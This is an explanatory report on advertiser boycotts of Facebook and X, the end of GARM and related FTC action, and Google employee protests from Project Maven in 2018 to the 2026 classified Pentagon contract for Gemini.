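Google could satisfy advertisers by protecting each one's own ads, but Facebook had no equivalent service to sell to a company that left out of concern about racism. Such a company also had less commercial reason to stay away, because it was giving up sales to benefit other people. Some participants were sincere and persistent, but one activist complained to Hill that companies claiming to have left were still advertising through Facebook. Reporters also began looking for such discrepancies, and their coverage went from admiring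 to sceptical.

Facebook could also point to its work with the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which brought large advertisers, their agencies and the main platforms together to agree on brand safety standards. The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) set up GARM in 2019, after a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. Local advertisers had responded with a boycott, and the alliance was meant to give the industry a more orderly way to press its complaints.

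During the 2020 boycott, Facebook's head of marketing cited GARM in messages to advertisers, and the company also mentioned it in a public point-by-point reply to the campaign's demands. Hill argues that this let Facebook show it met advertisers' standards without agreeing to what civil rights groups wanted. It probably helped separate advertisers from the civil rights groups, because a marketing director worried about a brand's image could accept GARM membership as an answer even if the Anti-Defamation League didn't.

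In July, however, GARM hadn't finished writing its standards. It published them that September, as a list of content unfit for any advertising and a scale of risk for everything else. Griffin (2023) reports in *From brand safety to suitability* that shortly after the boycott, the big platforms agreed to align their definitions of hate speech with the industry's. This was a real change, and the boycott may have hastened it, but advertisers had written the definitions. Hill found that the campaign's commitment to racial justice did not appear in GARM's documents.

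Griffin doubts that advertisers and racial justice campaigners generally want the same things. A soap company may prefer to avoid any argument about race, including posts by people who have suffered racism. GARM listed "debated sensitive social issue" among its risky subjects. Such standards can take money away from the speech that Stop Hate for Profit wanted to protect, much as YouTube's new rules had cost serious news channels some of their income.

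### The case that the boycott worked

The boycott's defenders judge it by its effect on Facebook's reputation and policies rather than by its effect on revenue. The organisers said they had forced "an unprecedented public examination" of the harm Facebook did to marginalised communities. Members of Congress raised the issue with Zuckerberg at a hearing in late July. Stephen Hahn-Griffiths of RepTrak, which measures corporate reputations, thought the lasting damage would come from people associating Facebook with hate speech.

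This fits King's finding that press coverage predicted concessions better than lost sales did. Investors admired Facebook, but much of the public already distrusted it after Cambridge Analytica, so more bad publicity was a plausible threat. The changes also pleased at least one company that was still refusing to buy ads on Facebook. In November, Clorox's marketing chief praised Facebook's recent progress against hate speech.

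Hill takes a middle position. She calls the boycott contested and symbolic, but thinks it added to the criticism that led Facebook to change its policies. The boycott also broke with a long history of advertisers using their influence mainly to protect themselves. Her view of its effect on Facebook seems fair, as long as "added to" means that the boycott was one source of pressure among several. Facebook's own employees, members of Congress and the civil rights auditors also criticized the company in 2020, and nobody has shown which changes it would have refused to make without the advertisers. The labels on politicians' posts are the best candidate, because Facebook announced them just as large brands were joining the boycott.

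### X's lawsuit and the end of GARM

GARM lasted until Elon Musk's company X, formerly Twitter, sued over a different boycott. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and cut the staff who enforced its rules, and many advertisers left. In July 2024, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing GARM of coordinating its members to deprive disfavoured media of money. The committee's Democrats argued in *Delusion of Collusion* that the Republicans had quoted selectively and that GARM was helping companies with a real risk to their brands.

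X sued the WFA and several advertisers on 6 August 2024, claiming that an illegal conspiracy had cost it billions of dollars. It alleged that at least 18 GARM members had stopped advertising on Twitter in the last two months of 2022 and that dozens more had cut their spending sharply. The WFA closed GARM three days after the suit was filed, before a court had considered the claim. X later added more companies to the suit. It dropped Unilever in October 2024 and the streaming service Twitch the following spring, after reaching deals with them, according to The Star's *Musk’s X reaches deal to drop Twitch from lawsuit over ad spending* (2025).

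American antitrust law forbids competitors from making some agreements that restrict trade, which can include agreeing not to deal with a particular company. A company that sues must show that reduced competition harmed it, not just that it lost customers. On 26 March 2026, Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's case because it had not met this test. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* describes her two main reasons. X had not alleged that the advertisers meant to help a rival platform take over the market, or that they had tried to stop X from selling ads to anyone else. In Boyle's words, they "merely decided that they would not buy from X".

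X appealed, and the dispute is now partly about whether Boyle applied the right test. The American Antitrust Institute, a research group that supports neither side, argues in *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* that she merged the question of whether X's losses are of a kind the law covers with the question of whether the alleged boycott harmed competition at all. The institute thinks the law covers the losses if a group of powerful buyers unlawfully shut X out, but it takes no position on whether competition was harmed. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, goes further in X's favour. He argues that when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a supplier, the supplier suffers the harm directly, so X should not have to show that one of its own competitors was involved.

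The Justice Department took X's side in August 2026, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands have since asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal of X's case. The WFA had already settled with X in July, promising never to restart its alliance, GARM, or anything similar (WFA, 2026).

### The FTC's orders against advertising agencies

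The FTC has targeted the agencies that buy ads for other companies. In 2025 it approved Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of its competitor IPG on condition that the merged company not withhold ads from publishers because of their political views, unless a client specifically told it to. The order also covers refusals based on whether a publisher spreads "misinformation", and a monitor takes complaints from outsiders.

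In April 2026, the FTC and eight states accused three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of illegally agreeing on common brand-safety standards through GARM and an American trade association. They argued that agencies should have competed to offer clients the best protection, and that the shared standards deprived some news sites of income. The agencies settled, so no court ruled on whether the standards were unlawful. The FTC announced that a court has approved orders banning such agreements.

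The FTC had less success against groups that monitor what platforms publish. In May 2025, it demanded records from Media Matters, a non-profit whose reporting on X had angered Musk. A judge blocked the demand that August, finding that it probably violated the group's right to free speech. An appeals court voted two to one to leave the block in place, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*. In April 2026, after settling with the agencies, the FTC withdrew its demands to Media Matters and two other organisations that track misinformation, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026).

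An advertiser can still leave a platform on its own, for any reason. Agencies now find it harder to decide for all their clients at once, as Havas did in Britain in 2017. Under the Omnicom order, an agency that wanted to leave a platform over its politics would need instructions from each client. The FTC's orders don't bind advertisers or civil rights groups, so a campaign like Stop Hate for Profit could still ask companies to join. But those companies would have to consider the cost of a lawsuit like X's, which took more than 19 months to dismiss and is still under appeal.

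## How Google employees ended the Project Maven contract

In June 2018, after three months of protest by its staff, Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that pledge in February 2025. Google's work on Maven ended in March 2019. Other contractors carried on, and the US military used Maven to choose targets in its 2026 war with Iran.

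### What Google built for the Pentagon

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the article by Conger and Cameron that revealed Google's role, reported that the military wanted software that could pick out vehicles and other objects in up to 38 categories. Maven also let analysts track people as they entered and left different places. The military had reportedly been using it against Islamic State since December 2017.

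Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven in September 2017, working through another contractor, ECS Federal. The terms prevented press releases unless both sides agreed. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quoted staff discussing how to handle the news. Fei-Fei Li, head scientist of Google's cloud division, warned that it would be "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, expected the contract to leak and wanted Google to announce it first, but Google never did.

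When the news broke, Google told reporters that it was supplying open-source software that flagged images for human review, for "non-offensive uses only". Google was more involved than this suggested. A Google team had visited an air force base to meet the analysts who would use the product, and its engineers were working with the military to improve it. The software did not fire weapons, but a vehicle that an analyst found with it might be a target, so whether its use was offensive depended on what the Air Force did next.

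### Three months of protest

Early in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military work. *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (BNN Bloomberg, 2018) cites sources who said the engineers got the feature postponed or scaled back. Colleagues called them the "Group of Nine", and current and former employees said their refusal helped set off the larger protest.

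Most staff outside the cloud division learned of Maven only in late February, when word spread on internal message boards and a mailing list. The press reported it in March. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, defended the project at a staff meeting and said the contract was worth "only" $9 million.

By early April, thousands of employees had signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai. The letter, published by IT-Online (2018), began by saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". The employees asked Pichai to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They also warned that the project would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent", according to an excerpt in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*. More than 4,000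 people eventually signed, or about 5% of full-time staff.

Gizmodo (2018) reported in May that about a dozen employees had resigned. Some thought people, not algorithms, should do work that could get someone killed. Others opposed all military work or complained that executives no longer listened to staff. One had decided they could not in good faith recommend joining Google. The company held debates with speakers for and against Maven but kept defending the contract.

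More than 90 academics also supported the employees, signing an open letter that asked Google to leave Maven and back a treaty against autonomous weapons, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. Two of the academics who wrote the letter had testified on such weapons at the United Nations, and a third had worked at Google.

The Intercept published the leaked emails on 31 May. They showed that Google expected $15 million from the contract, not $9 million, and hoped for much more later. The next day, Greene told cloud staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The protest had been growing for months, so the emails probably didn't decide the matter by themselves. But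 Google had known the story was coming, because The Intercept had asked it for comment.

A week later, Greene admitted to staff that the $9 million figure was wrong. She said she had not corrected it earlier because the correction would have leaked and started another round of press coverage.

### What the AI Principles promised

On 7 June, Pichai published Google's *AI Principles*, which ruled out AI for weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help to injure them. They also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", uses that broke international law, and uses likely to cause overall harm.

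The principles gave the employees less than they had asked for. Google could still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and veterans' healthcare. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Google hadn't explained which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose", or which surveillance norms it meant. Maven might even have been allowed, since Google had always described its work there as non-offensive. Google also warned at the end of the principles that the list of banned uses "may evolve".

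### Why Google gave way

The evidence that protest caused the decision is unusually direct. Gizmodo reported that Greene, at the meeting where she announced it, said Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company (quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract*, 2018). "Backlash" includes bad press as well as staff anger, but most of the bad press was about that anger.

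A dozen resignations from a workforce of about 80,000 did Google little harm, but many more engineers might have followed, or good candidates might have stopped applying. Google was trying to catch up with Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing, and its AI engineers could find well-paid work elsewhere. In Hirschman's terms, the few who left made the complaints of the 4,000 who stayed more believable. The Group of Nine's refusal was probably also more of a warning than an obstacle, because the air gap was not very difficult to build and Google could have found others to build it.

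Organising was also easy, because internal mailing lists and message boards let employees who had never met find one another and circulate a letter. In Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said the company later closed its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. She is a critic of the company, but if her account is right, managers also thought these forums had mattered.

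Above all, Google had little to lose by conceding. The letter had demanded that it cancel the contract, but Google worked until the 18 months were up, so it could still collect the $15 million. It gave up only the revenue that might have followed. Black had written that spending was budgeted at $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept read this as Google's expected revenue, but the wording could also mean the Pentagon's total spending on Maven, of which Google would have received only a part.

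The table shows how long Alphabet needed to earn each sum at stake, at its mid-2017 rate of $26 billion a quarter. The last row is for JEDI, a much larger Pentagon contract that Google was also pursuing.

| Sum | What it was | Time Alphabet needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | The contract's value, as Greene first gave it | 45 minutes |
| $15 million | Google's expected income over 18 months | 1¼ hours |
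| $250 million | Yearly spending foreseen in the leaked email | 21 hours |
| $1 billion | Average yearly value of all of JEDI | 3½ days |

But Maven was worth more to Google than its price. The Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which Black called "priceless", and she described the programme as directly related to the military's move to cloud computing. If leaving Maven had shut Google out of that business, conceding would have cost it far more than $15 million.

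### Whether Google gave up JEDI for its employees

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, was meant to move much of the Pentagon's data and computing to the cloud. In October 2018, Google announced that it would not bid. According to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, a spokesperson said this was because Google could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles and because it lacked government certifications that parts of the work required.

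The first reason suggests that employees lost Google a chance at $10 billion, though the chance was poor. Amazon and Microsoft were already certified to hold sensitive or classified data, and the Pentagon planned to choose a single winner. If Google had a 5% chance of winning, its expected income from bidding would have been $500 million over ten years, or $50 million a year, before costs. Google's spokesman also said the company would have bid for portions of JEDI if the contract had been open to several companies, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in pbokelly's blog post *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition* (2018).

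The employees may also have contributed to the second reason, because the Group of Nine had delayed a feature that would have helped Google qualify. But Google was already behind its rivals before the group refused to build the feature, so the refusal can't explain the whole gap.

Google kept seeking Pentagon business. The week it withdrew, Black told an interviewer that the company was "heavily pursuing" contracts that used several cloud providers (Edwards, 2018). The Pentagon awarded JEDI to Microsoft and later scrapped it. When the Pentagon announced a replacement to be shared among several companies, Google wanted to take part.

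*Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts* (Carpenter, 2021) reports that Michael Brown, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, thought Google's leaders had been "caught flat-footed" in 2018 and would resist their staff more firmly as the company bid for a new military contract. Brown noted that more Google employees were veterans or relatives of veterans than had joined the protests. A union representing 800 workers promised to fight the bid and win again. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that Google won a share of the $9 billion contract in December 2022, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

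The AI Principles were still in force, so they evidently did not rule out this kind of work. JEDI is therefore weak evidence that employees could make Google give up a large sum. Employees may have made the difference in Google's decision not to pursue a bid it expected to lose.

### Who took over Maven

Because Google let the contract run out, the Pentagon had nine months to find a replacement. In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that an unnamed technology company would take over Google's work on Maven and run some of it on Google's basic cloud service. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new company.

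Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies, became Maven's main contractor. Besides labeling objects in video, its Maven Smart System combines battlefield data from many sources, and in the Iran war it helped officers identify high-priority targets and choose weapons to attack them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

The United States and Israel began that war on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). On 9 March, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a "program of record" to give it stable funding, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. By then every regional US command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI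 Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

Google's employees could withhold only their own labour. Several large companies had competed for the original contract, and the Pentagon could keep using Google's open-source tools without paying Google. Google's departure may have delayed Maven, though there seems to be no public evidence either way. The campaign succeeded for employees who didn't want to work on drone targeting, but not for those who hoped to keep the technology from the military. The Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group, had seen this problem in April 2018, when it started a petition asking Amazon and IBM to refuse Pentagon work as well. Neither company faced a revolt on the scale of Google's that spring.

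### How long the weapons pledge lasted

Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025, six years and eight months after making them. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people used, and that governments and international bodies had since published their own standards. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on AI that "supports national security".

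Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the post did not mention the promises it was replacing. In place of the list of banned uses, Google said it would weigh each project's benefits against its risks and stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Amnesty International USA's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) called the change a dangerous precedent. The privacy group EPIC, in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025), urged Google to honour its earlier commitments. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) argued that the reversal showed why voluntary guidelines cannot replace law. Human Rights Watch admitted it was unclear how closely Google had followed the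 old principles, but said employees had at least been able to cite them when they objected to a project.

Although the spread of AI is a good reason to update a seven-year-old policy, it is a poor reason to drop a ban on weapons. Competition better explains Google's decision. In 2018, the pledge meant giving up a follow-up to a $15 million contract. By fiscal 2026, the US defence budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems, and Google's rivals were free to pursue all of it. The protest that had produced the pledge was long over, and no regulator or court could enforce Google's promise to the public. In 2026, the company signed a contract for classified military work despite new protests from its staff.

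## Google employee protest from the 2018 walkout to the 2026 Pentagon deal

After Maven, Google's employees kept winning changes to how the company treated its staff but had much less success against its government contracts. In November 2018, about 20,000 people walked out over sexual harassment, and within four months Google agreed to stop forcing employees' legal disputes into private arbitration. In April 2026, close to 600 employees asked Google to refuse classified military work. Google signed the Pentagon contract anyway and kept it when the number of signatures reached about 1,000.

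### The walkout and forced arbitration

On 25 October 2018, the *New York Times* reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android phone software, $90 million when he left in 2014, despite finding a sexual misconduct complaint against him credible. Rubin denied the accusation. A week after the report, about 20,000 employees and contractors walked out in some 50 cities, according to the organisers. Alphabet had roughly 94,000 employees at the time, so a far larger share of the workforce joined the walkout than the 5% that had signed the Maven letter.

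One of the main demands was an end to forced arbitration, which keeps an employee's complaint out of court and usually out of the news. The organisers also wanted equal pay, a public report on harassment, safer ways to report it, a more powerful diversity chief and an employee representative on the board. A week after the walkout, Pichai made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault. Some employees kept campaigning, and in February 2019 Google extended the change to all employee disputes, but it never gave employees a seat on the board.

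Ending forced arbitration exposed Google to more lawsuits but did not require it to give up any business, and Microsoft and Uber had already done the same for harassment claims. The concession also became hard to withdraw. In a 2020 settlement with shareholders, Alphabet promised to end mandatory arbitration of harassment and discrimination claims at all its companies. Since 2022, US law has let anyone with a sexual harassment or assault claim refuse arbitration.

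Two of the organisers, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, said in April 2019 that Google had punished them by changing their jobs. Google denied it. Both women had left the company by the end of July.

### Dragonfly and the AI ethics council

Dragonfly was a search app Google was developing for China that would have hidden content the Chinese government censors. Google had stopped running a censored search engine in mainland China in 2010. After The Intercept revealed the new project in August 2018, about 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for enough information to judge the ethics of their own work. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned. In November, several hundred employees signed a public letter asking Google to cancel the app, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had canceled it.

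Employees probably helped to stop Dragonfly, Google's planned app for China, but they had powerful allies. Vice President Mike Pence publicly told Google to end the project, members of Congress from both parties objected, and Google's privacy staff complained that the team had withheld information from them. Google was earning no revenue from the app, but cancelling it meant staying out of a country with about 800 million internet users, though nobody knew whether the Chinese government would have let Google return.

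In March 2019, Google named eight outsiders to a council that would advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned within days. Nine days after announcing the council, Google closed it. This went further than the petition had asked, and it eliminated a body that might have questioned Google's later military work. The council would have had little power, since it could only give advice and planned to meet four times that year.

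### Dismissals and a union without bargaining rights

Google became less tolerant of dissent during 2019. That August, it told staff not to let political arguments disrupt their work. In November, it fired four employees who had been active in protests, including a protest against its dealings with US Customs and Border Protection. Google said the four had broken data-security rules by searching for and sharing colleagues' documents. In December, it fired a fifth, Kathryn Spiers, who had written a browser notice telling colleagues about their right to organise.

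The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects that right, issued a complaint a year later accusing Google of spying on employees and illegally firing Spiers and one of the other four. Google could contest the accusation, and Spiers had by then been out of her job for a year. An employee deciding whether to join a protest could hardly count on such slow protection.

In January 2021, more than 200 workers launched the Alphabet Workers Union, and membership soon passed 800 at a company with more than 130,000 employees. American employers have to bargain only with a union that has shown majority support in a defined group of workers, and this union did not try to show that across Google. That choice let it admit contractors as well as employees, but it also meant Google did not have to negotiate with it.

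### Project Nimbus and the 2024 sit-ins

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to Israel's government. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract forbids the companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies. Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military uses. But training materials leaked in 2022 showed that its AI tools, including face detection and object tracking, were available to the defence ministry.

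On 16 April 2024, during the war in Gaza, employees occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and demanded that the company drop the contract. In Sunnyvale they sat in the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business. Police arrested nine people that evening. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all by the campaigners' count. The campaigners said some of those fired had only been standing nearby, while Google said it had confirmed that all of them had taken part in the disruption. Pichai told staff that Google was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

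Google kept the Nimbus contract. It could fire a few dozen protesters much more easily than the 20,000 employees who had joined the walkout, which concerned a grievance that many more employees shared. The terms of Nimbus also made it harder to drop than Maven, because Google could let the Maven contract expire, but leaving Nimbus early would have meant breaking an agreement with a government.

### The campaign against the 2026 Pentagon deal

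By early 2026, Google was negotiating to let the US military use Gemini, its main AI model, on classified networks. The Pentagon already used it for other work. In March, Google gave the department's three million staff Gemini agents that could summarise meetings and build budgets, as The Next Web reported. For classified work, the Pentagon wanted companies to permit every lawful use. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk.

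The most detailed account of the protest inside Google is *Why I Left Google DeepMind* by Alexander Turner, a research scientist there who spent two months trying to prevent the deal and resigned after it. Turner is openly disappointed with senior colleagues and leaves out most of what they told him in private. The account is one participant's view, and readers cannot check parts of it.

Turner thought Google would ignore another mass petition, or even the loss of 100 engineers. He decided to focus on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project, who in 2018 had signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In late February, Turner and a few friends took a day or two to collect about 250 signatures from research staff, asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that allowed mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without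 human control. Around 800 Google employees also signed a letter with OpenAI staff in support of Anthropic.

In March, Dean signed a legal brief backing Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner had encouraged him to sign and had recruited 8 of the 18 signatories from DeepMind. According to a *New York Times* report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were already reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Maven, and the brief added to their concern. The Maven protest was still affecting Google's business eight years later because it had led some officials to wonder whether the company would withdraw again.

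Turner also spent his holidays writing 25 pages of rules that Google could offer the Pentagon. They would bar the company's AI from selecting and attacking targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, and from turning bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already under investigation. They would still allow missile defence and most intelligence analysis. A panel of seven senior staff, reporting to the chief scientist, would advise on contracts, and AI employees would learn from a yearly report when executives had overruled the panel. To make the plan easier to accept, Turner limited any delay to ten days and gave the cloud division two of the seven seats.

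Over lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean lead the panel, but Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April, Turner wrote to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the rules. By Turner's account, they had not done so when Google signed the contract. Senior managers had kept assuring him that Google would never accept such a deal.

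The public letter came last. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on 27 April that hundreds of AI researchers had asked Pichai to turn down all classified work. The signatories eventually included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. They argued that classified networks are cut off from the outside world, so Google could not see or stop what the military did with Gemini. Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work went too far.

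### What Google signed

News of the signed contract broke the next day. The contract allows use for "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust Gemini's safety settings and filters at the government's request. The two sides agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google has no right to veto lawful military decisions.

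Legal experts told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that the phrase "should not be used for" does not create an enforceable duty for the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said OpenAI's contract did seem to guarantee that the military would not use its models for some kinds of domestic surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so unpublished clauses might weaken that guarantee.

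Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. The memo didn't mention the new contract, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously. The researcher said the open letter had about 1,000 signatures, but that many employees still knew nothing about the deal.

On 11 February that year, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Turner. This suggests the review could still block obvious weapons work. But it can only consider projects submitted to it, and the new contract lets the Pentagon choose its own uses for Gemini without submitting each one to Google.

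### Resignations and the union vote at DeepMind

A few employees have resigned over the military work and publicly explained why. René Mayrhofer, a director working on Android security, announced in June that he would leave. The headline of Collins's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (2026) comes from his statement. In October, the researcher Andreas Kirsch and the engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned from DeepMind. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified use, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

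Liguori had been working on AI to save energy in the electricity grid. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after the deal was announced, using sick leave and holiday until she formally resigned. By speaking to reporters, she broke a lifetime contractual ban on criticising Google. Breese reported that within about two weeks, Google told its British staff it would not enforce the ban against people who criticised the company after leaving. Google also promised gentler terms for new employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

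This was a gain for future critics, but Google gave up little. British law already overrides contract terms that stop workers from reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, and suing Liguori would have drawn more attention to her complaint. She had also wanted Google to stop supplying the American and Israeli militaries, but it kept both contracts. There seems to be no public report of any change to the Pentagon deal since April.

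DeepMind's British staff are also trying to unionise. On 5 May, they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) quoted the Communication Workers Union as saying that the workers wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. Talks with managers failed. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting, says that on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which rules on such disputes in Britain, to allow a ballot. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

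*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a sympathetic article published on 1 December, reports that the vote has not yet taken place and would cover about 1,200 people. The organisers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. DeepMind's lawyers reply that staff can bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts the company accepts. British law largely supports the lawyers, because a union that wins recognition through the committee can normally force negotiations only over pay, hours and holidays. Even if the staff win the ballot, they could still need Google's consent, or the threat of a strike, to get what they most want.

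Another union, Prospect, gained permission in November to recruit inside Google's British offices. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a new law that lets unions into workplaces.

### Why employees had less influence than in 2018

The campaign against the 2026 deal demanded more than the one against Maven but was smaller, even though the company had more than doubled in size to roughly 190,000 people.

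| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified use of Gemini, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | More than 4,000, about 5% of staff | About 1,000, about 0.5% of staff |
| Resignations | About a dozen | At least four explained in public |
| Demand | Cancel one contract and ban work on warfare technology | Refuse all classified work |
| Other companies | Several wanted the work | Six signed similar agreements |
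| Result | Google let the contract expire | Google signed |

Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, blames layoffs and cost-cutting for weakening tech workers, and says companies now think AI may replace some of them. This explanation fits Google as a whole better than the people who build Gemini. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind had not laid anyone off in years and was worried about losing researchers, but one colleague told the BBC that people early in their careers could replace those who left.

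Google has also closed many of the internal forums where the Maven protest grew, but its staff can still gather thousands of signatures. In July 2026, union leaders gave Pichai a petition for layoff protections with 4,500 signatures, more than four times as many as the Pentagon letter had, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Layoffs threatened employees' own jobs and were widely reported, while the Pentagon talks were secret and concerned a use of Gemini that most employees would never see. Secrecy and lack of interest may have kept down the number of people who signed the Pentagon letter as much as the loss of the forums did.

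Some employees also feared retaliation. The Next Web reported that a third of those who signed the April letter withheld their names for this reason. Google does not appear to have fired anyone for opposing Maven, but employees in 2026 knew that it had fired workers who protested Nimbus.

Refusing the Pentagon was riskier for Google in 2026 than in 2018 because the government had changed how it treated companies that refused. After Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, the government ordered defence contractors as well as the military to stop using Anthropic's products. Google sells computing services to businesses of every kind, so a similar order could have cost it far more than its military contracts were worth. The willingness of rivals to sign is a weaker explanation for Google's decision, since Amazon and Microsoft also wanted Pentagon work in 2018 and Google left Maven anyway.

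Those contracts are still small beside the rest of Google's cloud business. Google Cloud's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $24.8 billion, up 82% in a year, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌AI部门大洗牌，首席科学家Jeff Dean离职* (李, 2026). Google won a Pentagon cloud contract with three rivals in 2022, and an equal share of it would bring in at most $2.25 billion over several years. Google Cloud now takes in that much in a little over eight days. Executives may care more about future military spending, but the immediate danger in refusing was that the government could harm Google's other business.

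Fear of punishment doesn't fully explain Google's Pentagon deal. Google refused to leave Nimbus in 2024 and dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, both before the Pentagon punished Anthropic. If OpenAI did get a firmer promise on surveillance from the same officials, Google could probably have asked for one without being blacklisted. Its leaders seem to have wanted military business already, and the treatment of Anthropic gave them another reason to take it. A protest as large as the one against Maven would have been harder to ignore, but it might well have failed too.

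### Whether a few star researchers matter more

Turner based his plan on the idea that AI companies depend on a few people they cannot easily replace. He reasoned that if Dean told Pichai he would leave over the deal, Google might fear for Gemini more than it feared the government. He preferred one person to a group of ten because Pichai could break up a group with a few large retention bonuses. Some members might stay, and the others would then doubt that leaving would achieve anything.

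Events after the deal give this idea some support. Dean left Google on 5 August, as SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reported, and Alphabet's shares fell about 4%. Breese puts the company's value at around $3.5 trillion, so a 4% fall would be a paper loss of about $140 billion, many times the value of any military contract open to Google.

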